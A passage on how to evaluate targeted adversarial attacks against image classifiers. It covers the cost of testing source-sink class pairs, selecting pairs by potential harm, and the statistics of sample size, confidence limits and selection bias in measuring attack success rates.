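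Trying every source-sink pair once is realistic for the smaller datasets. If each pattern took one minute to compute on one processor, the 90 CIFAR-10 pairs would take an hour and a half, and the 1,806 traffic-sign pairs about 30 hours. ImageNet's 999,000 pairs would take almost two years.

For ImageNet, the tester could first compute one pattern per source class, allowing any wrong label. This would take about 17 hours at the same speed. As with certification, if the error on a source class were low enough, the tester could skip all 999 of its pairs. But here, skipping them is safe only if the search finds a pattern nearly as strong as the strongest possible one.

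The tester can also use the wrong labels from this first search to choose which sinks to try. On an undefended network, there may be one obvious sink. The hardened networks of Mummadi and colleagues spread their errors over more classes, so the tester would have to try several sinks for each source.

The results should include pairs chosen for the harm they could cause as well as those that are easiest to attack. A car maker needs to know how easily an attack can change "turn right" to "turn left", even if another pair is more vulnerable. Attacks on very large groups of classes are a poor substitute for attacks on a single class. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues found that selectivity was best when the attacker chose at most 10 classes or more than 90, and worse in between. A test on half the classes would therefore make attacking one class selectively look harder than it is.

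### How many images are enough

The number of source images limits how precisely a test can measure source fooling. If the true rate is p and the test uses n independent images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An ImageNet class has 50 validation images, so an attack success rate of 75% measured on them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the attack succeeds on 38 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 86%.

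Benz and colleagues tested ten ImageNet pairs on ResNet-50 and found source fooling ratios from 62% to 94%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, and subtracting its variance from the total leaves a real spread between pairs of about 8 points. The pairs do differ, but a difference such as 66% against 74% is four images and could easily be chance.

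An attack that fails on every source image tested could still have a success rate above zero. The table gives the highest rate that remains plausible in that case, at 95% confidence, as well as the standard error at a rate of 75%.

| Source images | Standard error at 75% | Upper limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.1 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | 2.5 points | 1.0% |
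| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.3% |

These limits apply only to one fixed pattern on new images. The search may have missed a stronger pattern, and testing on more images can't reveal whether it did.

Comparing two defences takes even more images. Suppose their true source fooling ratios are 20% and 30%. With 50 images for each, the standard error of the difference is almost 9 points, about as large as the difference. A test would need about 290 images per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same images for both defences will usually reduce this number, because the tester can compare the results image by image.

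Searching for the worst pair also tends to overstate that pair's rate. Suppose 1,000 pairs all have a true rate of 20%, and the tester measures each on 50 independent images. The highest measured rate will typically be about 40% by chance alone. Step 4 avoids this error by using separate images for selection and measurement, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so an even split would leave 25 for each purpose.

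Training images are a poor way to fill the gap if the developer also used them to train the defence. Pooling 20 source classes would provide 1,000 validation images and a precise average, but that average could again hide one vulnerable class. A firm claim about a single ImageNet class therefore requires new photographs. At a rate of 75%, about 470 would give a standard error of 2 percentage points. CIFAR-10 is easier to start with because its test set already has 1,000 images per class.
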